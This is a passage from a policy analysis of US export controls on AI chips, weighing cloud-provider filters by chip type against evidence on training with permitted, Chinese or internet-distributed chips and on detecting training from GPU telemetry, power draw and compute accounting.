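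Recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see, seem to run well without barred chips. They made up about 74 percent of the work on Alibaba's A10s and 58 percent on its L20s, but only 2 percent on its H800s. They also rely heavily on CPUs. The median request was 24 CPU cores for a job predicting what users would click on, compared with four for a Qwen job. Alibaba's experience shows that a very large online business can run on A10s, though it might have chosen other chips if export controls hadn't limited what it could buy. The November 2026 rule also has an exception for recommender systems.

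Scientific programs vary in how much they benefit from export-barred chips. Many physics and chemistry programs calculate with 64-bit numbers, while AI chips get their high TPP from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. On ordinary 64-bit calculations, the permitted V100 reaches about 80 percent of the A100's peak speed, even though its TPP is well under half as high. Sometimes the CPUs limit the speed, so a faster GPU hardly helps. *Usage of GPUs for ALICE Run 3 Offline Reconstruction on the GRID* (2026) describes processing data from ALICE, a particle detector at CERN, with either one A100 or four of AMD's much weaker MI50s, using 64 CPU cores in both cases. Together, the four MI50s should be twice as fast as the A100, but the CPUs are too slow to make use of the extra speed.

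Drug discovery combines several of these jobs. Many kinds of GPU can simulate how a molecule moves, and a company that screens thousands of molecules can spread them over many cheap chips. Predicting the structure of a large protein complex is harder to do on cheap chips, because the calculation may not fit in a V100's memory.

Studios that render films want chips with ray-tracing circuits, which the L40 and the RTX 4090 have but the H100 lacks. The permitted A10 also has them, so a studio could switch to it and wait longer for each frame.

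### Counting customers and counting chip-hours

Most of the 1,000 foreign customers in the earlier example rented ordinary machines. This example also uses invented numbers, but all 1,000 customers rent barred chips over a year, and ten of them do frontier training.

| Invented customer group | Customers | Average chips each | Total chips | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, studios and small firms | 800 | 5 | 4,000 | 2% |
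| Fine-tuning, simulation and drug discovery | 170 | 100 | 17,000 | 11% |
| Large inference and recommender services | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 25% |
| Frontier developers | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 62% |

If the filter blocks all 1,000 customers, it wrongly blocks 990 of them, or 99 percent. But the other ten, the frontier developers, account for 62 percent of the chip-hours it cuts off. In Acme's log, too, a few enormous jobs use nearly all the GPU time.

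The share of customers is the right measure for anything that happens once per customer, such as changing providers, applying for a licence or complaining to a government. If an official knows only that a company rents barred chips, it also gives the chance that the company is doing frontier training, which is 1 percent in this example. Chip-hours are more useful for judging how well the filter targets computing power and how much of the providers' lost income comes from harmless work. Neither measure counts frontier runs on permitted chips.

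The 62 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If one of the 20 large services ran a popular chatbot on 50,000 chips instead of 2,000, the frontier developers' share would drop to 48 percent. That number of chips is plausible, given that OpenAI's inference in 2025 took the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s. The figure also counts everything the ten developers do as frontier training. If they used all their chips for R&D, and final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of R&D compute, as Denain and Wu found, then final runs would make up only 6 to 14 percent of all chip-hours in the table.

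Exempting customers who rent fewer than 1,000 barred chips would cut the number of restricted customers from 1,000 to 30 while exempting only 13 percent of the chip-hours. Two-thirds of the remaining 30 would still be harmless. A developer could also avoid the restriction by splitting its order among several accounts, so the provider would need to know which accounts belong to the same developer.

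Frontier developers may be more common among real foreign customers than in the published logs. Alibaba's log covers its own departments, and universities mostly serve their own staff and students. A Chinese AI company that can't buy barred chips has an unusually strong reason to rent them, and MiniMax, for example, uses only cloud services for its R&D computing. This could raise the developers' share of chip-hours considerably. It is much less likely to make the filter accurate when measured by customer, because few companies can afford frontier training. At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume for an H800, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days costs $32 million to $65 million. Even if 50 of the 1,000 customers were frontier developers, the filter would be wrong about 95 percent of the customers.

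## Training on permitted or scattered chips

A filter that restricts a lot of harmless work might still be worth having if it caught nearly all frontier training. Whether it would depends on its second assumption, that nobody can train a frontier model without barred chips, and in practice without thousands of them in one place. Developers have tested this assumption with weaker Nvidia chips, Chinese chips and computers scattered across the internet.

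### Replacing 1,000 H100s

The table shows how many permitted chips are needed to match the peak 16-bit arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s, based on Nvidia's published specifications. The H20 is below the published thresholds but has needed an export licence since April 2025.

| Chip | Number needed | Memory per chip | Fastest link to neighbouring chips | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
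| H100 | 1,000 | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | 0.7 MW |
| H20 | 6,700 | 96 GB | 900 GB/s | 2.7 MW |
| V100 | 7,900 | 32 GB | 300 GB/s | 2.4 MW |
| A10 | 7,900 | 24 GB | 64 GB/s | 1.2 MW |
| T4 | 15,200 | 16 GB | 32 GB/s | 1.1 MW |

A large company could afford any of these. At 40 percent of peak, the chips in each row would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 32,500 H100s, 217,000 H20s or 257,000 V100s, which is much harder but not physically impossible.

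Most permitted chips would fall well short of 40 percent, though, partly because of their limited memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips store the adjustments and some running averages as well as the parameters themselves. A model with 671 billion parameters would need nearly 11,000 gigabytes, which would fill about 135 H100s or 670 T4s. Splitting the model into more pieces makes the chips pass more intermediate results to one another.

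A10s also exchange data more slowly than H100s, because an A10's link has about a fourteenth of the capacity and the connections between servers are slower than those inside them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet, explains that no chip in a conventional run can start the next step until every chip has finished the current one, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A run with 6.7 times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip would be interrupted roughly every 28 minutes.

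Low-precision training puts older chips at a greater disadvantage. An H100 doubles its speed on 8-bit numbers, while a V100 has no comparable fast mode, so a developer who trained mainly in 8-bit would need about 16 V100s to match one H100.

The power figures leave out the rest of the equipment. The H20s would fill more than 800 eight-chip servers, compared with 125 for the H100s, and each server needs its own processors, fans and network connections. Still, the H20 should come closer than the other chips to the ratio its specifications imply, because it has as much link capacity as the H100 and more memory. However, a foreign cloud customer would have trouble finding thousands of H20s outside China.

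### Weaker Nvidia chips

The best-known case of training on weaker hardware is DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which are H100s with slower links. Pretraining took less than two months. The full run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That cost excludes earlier research and experiments.

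DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only some of its parameters, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ with a different method. DeepSeek's numbers are at least consistent with each other, though some people doubt them. They imply that each H800 averaged about a third of its 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a large run.

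*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts this with Llama 3.1 405B, which took Meta 30.84 million H100-hours to train and performed about as well or worse. Llama's run involved roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so DeepSeek used about an eleventh of the GPU-hours to do about a twelfth of the arithmetic. The two companies got nearly the same work out of each chip per hour, so the comparison reveals less about the chips than it seems to. DeepSeek saved most of its computing through the design of its model.

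DeepSeek had to work around the H800's slower links. Avraham and colleagues describe how it avoided the training method that sends the most data between neighbouring chips and limited how many servers each token could pass through. With these changes, the slower links seem to have hindered its training fairly little.

However, today's filter would cover a run like DeepSeek-V3's, because the H800, the chip it used 2,048 of, has been barred since October 2023. The filter would also cover the runs behind other Chinese models from the period. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for training Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which has 300 billion parameters. MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model, at a cost of about $0.53 million. These runs show that developers can make strong models with a few thousand barred chips, or do the later stages of training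 with a few hundred, so exempting small orders from the filter would be risky.

A large model trained on H20s would be much stronger evidence against the filter, but no developer seems to have published one. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes research models pretrained on H20s. The largest has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 200 billion tokens. Its training took about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, around a nine-hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's total. Larger examples may be missing more because the H20 is better suited to inference than because it can't train large models. A company with thousands of H20s would probably rather use their fast memory for inference and train on other chips.

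Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, has made the most direct claim that weaker chips can be economical. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with about 290 billion parameters, of which about 29 billion are active. The paper estimates that training it on a trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, would cost 6.35 million yuan on high-performance hardware and 5.08 million yuan (about $700,000) on Ant's lower-specification system, or 20 percent less. Ling-Plus performed comparably to other models of its size.

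The saving depends on what each type of chip costs to rent, and export controls raise the price of powerful chips in China. A customer in Singapore or Frankfurt, who can rent H100s at the ordinary price, might save nothing. Ant also doesn't name its chips, so we can't tell how many of them a filter would have allowed. Even so, if weaker chips cost only slightly more per operation, a developer that can't get better ones can reasonably fall back on them, provided it can find enough.

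### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Huawei has used them to train its own Pangu models since before the current shortage of Nvidia chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, all active, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. That works out to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as for DeepSeek-V3. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), published a month later, describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent of their peak speed. Huawei rated it as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released that January.

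Several organisations have since made larger claims. The FLOP figures below use the six-operations rule where the developer has given enough information.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Chips | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 Ascend | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 | 2025 | 74 billion (15 billion) | Ascend | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
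| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | August 2026 | 505 billion | Ascend 910B | No estimate |
| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | No estimate |

The figure of 24 trillion tokens behind the second row comes from Huawei's page for *openPangu-R-72B-2512*. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) notes that nobody had yet validated Huawei's account of how it trained the 505-billion-parameter model. Claims about records are also unreliable. Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026) calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open model trained entirely on Chinese technology, although two larger ones had come out earlier that year.

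LongCat-2.0 matters most here because its developer, the food-delivery company Meituan, has compared it with recent American models. In its description of *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan reports a score of 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 73.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 78.9. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, LongCat-2.0 scored 88.9 and the three American models scored between 92 and 95. Meituan tested its own model and took most of the rival models' scores on these two benchmarks from their developers, so small differences don't mean much. But LongCat-2.0 was clearly in the same range as strong American models of early 2026.

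Meituan hasn't disclosed who made the chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, but it does say that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, each chip averaged at most about 58 trillion operations a second, around a sixth of what DeepSeek got from an H800. The estimate is crude because the rule of thumb behind it leaves out some of the work of processing long documents. Still, it suggests that Meituan needed a very large number of chips for work that a much smaller Nvidia cluster could have done.

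Other Chinese developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion about cost. Shortly before Meituan's release, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. In September, The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still relied largely on Nvidia for training and used more Chinese chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

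Post-training, the shorter stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and reason, is moving to Chinese chips sooner than pretraining. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on a large Ascend system. Feng treated this as a notable advance in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026) because Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

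Software is part of the difficulty. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, was trained entirely on Ascend chips. Its developers had to adapt their code to differences in basic operations, the behaviour of optimised routines and the amount of memory. One component depended on FlashAttention, a software library that doesn't exist for Ascend, so they rebuilt part of that component. This work is tedious but feasible, and developers have less of it to do each time someone publishes a solution.

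This doesn't mean that frontier training can use weak chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which a chip of any size is barred. (The article's figure for Nvidia's H200 is four times as high, but that appears to be the sparse rate, and the ordinary rate is about twice the Ascend's.) If an American cloud rented out these chips, a filter based on the legal definition would include them, but Huawei rents them out itself, so the filter doesn't cover them.

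Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei already had cloud regions in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Hong Kong, plus a joint local cloud in Malaysia. According to Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific*, the Singapore operation of the Chinese speech-technology company iFLYTEK trained language models on Huawei Cloud for 60 days without interruption. It is unclear which chips it used.

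Huawei's supply of AI chips to foreign customers is probably small for now. In September, its rotating chairman Eric Xu said that the company couldn't meet demand in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, though it was sending limited volumes to some countries, Tom's Hardware reports. Huawei had also raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times. Still, Patrick (2026) reported in June that the company was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, and The Business Times reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a state project worth about $494 million. US officials had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. It is doubtful how far they could enforce that against a foreign customer renting from a Chinese cloud.

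### Training across distant sites

A developer might also try to combine many small pools of chips in different places. This is difficult because the sites have to keep synchronizing what the model has learned.

Suppose two sites each hold a copy of the same model and train it on different examples. After every batch, each site calculates adjustments to the parameters. In a conventional run, the sites then exchange and average these adjustments to keep their copies from drifting apart. The adjustments take up about as much space as the model, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* puts the frequency of exchanges at several times a second.

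A single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. The full run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years. This calculation is from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which reviews more than 100 papers on the subject.

The main solution is for sites to exchange data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps, then shares the total change to its copy of the model since the last exchange. Researchers at Google found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges, cutting traffic 500-fold, with a small loss of quality. Developers can also shrink each exchange by sending only the largest changes at low precision and saving the remainder for later.

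The loss in efficiency grows with the number of sites, because the copies of the model have more chances to diverge. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as giving up a third of the training compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised run to get the same result, though nobody has tried this.

Another approach splits the model so that each participant holds only a few of its layers and passes results to whoever holds the next ones. This lets people with small consumer GPUs take part. With bigger models, participants spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the calculation inside them.

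The table lists the largest public pretraining runs conducted over the internet. Its last column compares their compute with that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI has estimated took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Estimated FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
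| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors' machines | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Groups of eight or more B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained over the internet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, Consilience 24.2 and Covenant-72B 67.1. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. Training over the internet can therefore produce a decent model, but Covenant-72B is comparable to a model Meta released in 2023.

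The participants who trained Covenant-72B cut traffic more than 4,000-fold by taking 30 training steps between exchanges and compressing each exchange by a factor of more than 146. But the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which are barred chips even when rented from a cloud in small numbers. Scattering a run therefore makes it harder to detect under a rule that applies only to large clusters, but not under one that applies to every chip.

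Pluralis-8B is more relevant to the filter. Avraham and colleagues trained it for 40 days with volunteers, who joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised H100 cluster, and its error rate stayed close to that of a conventional run. This shows that training can tolerate mixed, unreliable consumer hardware. But DeepSeek-V3 took about 130 times as much computation, and was itself far below the largest runs of its time.

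Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered chips than pretraining. Most of the machines only have to run the model and send back its attempts, and they can use a copy that is a few updates out of date. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on attempts from more than 800 machines. These machines used four times as much computing as those updating the model. Since reinforcement learning takes up a growing part of some developers' budgets, the share of training that doesn't need closely linked chips is probably growing too. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster.

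Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough chips. Slow connections probably wouldn't prevent it. The largest network it found in late 2025 had about a 300th of the speed of a leading data centre. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project ever, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷, but somebody would have to give thousands of owners a reason to join. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs won't catch up this decade.

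*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that one company training across several of its own data centres is a different case, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Such a company can lay fast fibre between sites and fill them with identical chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) continues Google's work on keeping loosely connected runs going when parts of them fail. Such work makes it less safe to assume that a frontier run has to be in one building, but the buildings would still contain barred chips.

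### What is possible and what is competitive

The largest published training run on permitted chips, Chinese chips or scattered chips linked over the internet used about 10²⁵ operations. That is about 2 percent of Grok 4's compute, and frontier runs have kept growing. If "frontier" is defined by compute, as it has been so far, the assumption that frontier training needs many powerful chips holds up quite well.

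It holds up less well if a government cares about what the model can do. LongCat-2.0 scored within a few points of leading American models on several tests with a small fraction of Grok 4's compute. Better designs reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and a developer doesn't need to match the world's largest run to reach the abilities that the largest runs produced a year or two earlier.

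Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, can further reduce the compute a developer needs. It saves much of the trial and error that produced those answers. DeepSeek used it to pass on some of R1's reasoning ability to V3, and reports only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, or about 0.2 percent of the total. That figure doesn't include the compute used for R1. The *INTELLECT-3* (2025) report cites a public dataset of answers distilled from a later version of R1, which lets other developers benefit from that work without repeating it. Distillation helps a developer catch up much more than it helps one get ahead, because someone has to train the stronger model first.

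Training on weaker chips is possible, but a developer who does so spends more on electricity, waits longer for each experiment and has fewer engineers free to work on the model itself. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" for his company, rather than money. His statement and Chinese laboratories' continued preference for Nvidia both suggest that permitted chips are not a good substitute.

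A cloud filter would therefore probably slow down a developer that relied on rented barred chips, even if it couldn't stop the training. But it wouldn't have affected LongCat-2.0, the most capable of the models in this evidence that were trained without Nvidia chips. Meituan trained it on a Chinese cluster with Chinese chips, so no American cloud provider received a request it could refuse.

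## Whether a provider can recognise training directly

The chip-type filter is attractive mainly because a provider can apply it without finding out what its customers are doing. If providers could easily recognise training without reading customers' data, there would be much less reason to accept a filter that restricts so much harmless work. Providers already measure a good deal of what happens on their machines, and in 2026 several researchers tested how well such measurements reveal training.

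### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that cloud providers collect, based on interviews with six of them. Billing records show the type and number of chips each customer rents and for how long, and are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also measure power draw and the traffic between servers to keep their equipment working. They know which servers have fast links to one another and could therefore work on the same job. Some record how busy each chip is and how quickly it reads from memory. Providers don't normally look at customers' code or data.

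Frontier training should stand out in these measurements. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to keep tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day, and its load varies with how many people are using it.

Their method for recognising a workload has four steps:

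1. The provider lists the combinations of chip type and quantity that would let a customer train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each combination and records the measurements.
3. It uses these records to set thresholds or to build a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones), and then tests the result.
4. When a customer wants one of the listed combinations, the provider checks who the customer is, asks what it plans to run and compares the answer with the classifier's output. Staff look into doubtful cases.

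The first step also filters by hardware, but it takes quantity into account, so a video company that rented a few L4s would never reach the classifier.

The provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simple version uses the earlier formula for training compute and assumes that the chips run at some share of their peak speed. A more accurate version replaces that assumption with measurements of chip activity, memory traffic or power. Either way, the customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run. A customer with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the provider can rule out a run of that size without knowing anything else about the work.

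Heim and colleagues judged both techniques likely to be feasible but did not test them. Their best evidence on classification came from labelled jobs on MIT's Supercloud, where classifiers had told ten kinds of neural network apart with 95 percent accuracy. That is weak evidence that a provider could recognise training, because the classifiers did not have to distinguish it from other work. Heim and colleagues also warned that researchers had mostly generated their own labelled jobs on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if providers had to report suspicious customers to a regulator.

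### Tests on real and simulated hardware

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the test closest to a cloud provider's situation. The test used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings once a second doesn't noticeably slow the customer's job, and they contain no information about the model or its data.

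The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 that they disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier labelled each job as training or not training, and was right 98.2 percent of the time on jobs it had not learned from. It missed about 1 percent of the training jobs and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the others as training.

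A new run of a familiar program is a fairly easy test, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on whole categories it had not seen. Average accuracy was 97.6 percent when they withheld one ordinary workload at a time, and at least 99.4 percent when they withheld a GPU model. The classifier had therefore learned something more general than the patterns of particular programs or chips. Accuracy fell to an average of 92.2 percent on unfamiliar disguises, and to between 43 and 87 percent on disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier.

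The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. No job used more than eight GPUs, and all the jobs together took about 117 GPU-hours. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that used several GPUs. But results from jobs on at most eight GPUs may not hold for runs on 10,000.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how the errors are distributed. The classifier judged half-minute stretches of activity, of which there are 2,880 in a day. If the errors fell at random, a legitimate chatbot service would set off about 88 false alarms a day, which a provider could handle by looking at longer periods. It would be worse if the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of harmless work, because the same customers would then look suspicious every day.

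A provider can't always take readings from inside a server. Some customers rent whole servers and install their own operating systems, so the provider may have to rely on measurements from outside the machine.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried one such measurement by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on language models absent from its training data. Training stood out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power when it updates the model's parameters, a step limited by memory speed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip, and fitting a probe to every GPU in a data centre would be inconvenient.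 The technique makes more sense for an outside inspector who doesn't trust the operator's own readings.

A meter on the whole building would be much simpler. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then draw less while they exchange updates, roughly once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training and gave false alarms in 1 percent of the windows without training. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

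However, Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated power data. They based the training half of the simulation on published measurements but invented the inference half, which they haven't checked against real traces. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives some support for the underlying difference, citing an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare, because the chips all peak together, while inference left about 21 percent. But the method detects a rhythm, and offline inference can produce a similar one. Offline inference took a larger share of Alibaba's 2025 workload than training did, so providers could often mistake it for training. Data centres may also install equipment to smooth their power draw for the sake of the electricity grid, which would hide the rhythm for honest and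 dishonest customers alike.

Disguising training is possible but expensive. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective disguise in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues let 13 percent of runs escape a full day of monitoring, but in a small experiment it took 93 percent more compute to train a model to the same standard. If that increase held for large models, it would add roughly $30 million to $60 million to the cost of renting 10,000 H800s for 90 days. The added cost would be a real deterrent, though a developer might still pay it.

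### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because it can look like inference without any disguise. Most of the chips may be generating attempts at tasks, as they were for the Beam model. A classifier that examined each of Beam's GPUs separately during that stage could have correctly labelled 80 to 84 percent of them as performing inference, even though they were part of a training run.

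This could lead a provider to badly underestimate the run's size. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, using a third for pretraining and the rest for reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of the reinforcement-learning operations go into generating attempts. A provider that counted only the operations it recognised as training would record 7 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the run was below 10²⁶.

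The experiments so far give little indication of how well a classifier would recognise reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's summary of their training runs lists supervised training, training spread over several GPUs, fine-tuning and disguised training, but not reinforcement learning. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made includes at least one complete parameter update, whereas a GPU that only generates attempts never performs one. Kimpson and colleagues exclude training that doesn't proceed in synchronised steps.

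A provider might do better by looking at the whole cluster. Chips that serve a chatbot send their answers out to the internet, while chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning send them to the machines doing the training and regularly receive new parameters back. A provider that hosted both the chips and the training machines would see this traffic. But when Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with attempts from scattered machines, the owner of any one machine would have seen a model answering questions for someone elsewhere.

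*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. It cites changes in how the workloads look, models that become more capable by computing for longer when they answer, and more powerful fine-tuning methods. If a developer can get dangerous abilities through longer computation or fine-tuning, a provider that recognised all pretraining would still miss part of what a government cares about.

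With a chip-type filter, the provider doesn't need to determine whether a customer is using a barred chip to update parameters or to generate attempts, because the filter restricts the chip in both cases.

### Counting compute

A provider could also avoid the difficulty by counting all of a customer's computing, whatever it is for. Heim and Egan proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme of this kind. Providers would verify the identity of anyone whose use exceeded a set amount, watch for fraud and evasion, and refuse service where they found a national security risk. For customers below that amount, they would only report regional totals to the Commerce Department every six months. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals might mean that developers were splitting up large runs or sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training.

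The full scheme remains a proposal, although the November 2026 rule requires some customer checks. The US government came closest to it under President Biden. His executive order called for reports on large models that could help with cyberattacks. It initially defined these models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department was to update that definition. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would make providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report the training of such models. It had not finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later and Trump revoked the order.

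An operation count has an advantage over the chip-type filter because it also covers permitted chips. It would include a developer who reached 10²⁶ operations with 257,000 V100s and exclude a hospital with five H100s. But it doesn't distinguish training a model from running a very popular chatbot. A chatbot service that kept 50,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak would pass 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

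The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. The same calculation gives about 38,000 if it uses the fastest H100's rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because no existing model had reached it and the next generation probably would. Grok 4 has since used about five times as much, so the threshold now covers models at the frontier. However, LongCat-2.0 scored close to strong American models with about a tenth of 10²⁶. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ operations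 in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models, which is the opposite of the problem with a fixed chip threshold.

### Work divided among providers

A provider can count only the computing it supplies. If three providers each host 4 × 10²⁵ operations of the same training run, the run exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but no single provider's records show this. Banks have a similar problem with customers who break up large payments to stay below a reporting limit, which is called structuring.

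Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. The body would add up each customer's jobs and check whether jobs running at the same time were exchanging a lot of data. It would also consider how fast the customer was computing, since a high rate can reveal a large run before the total does.

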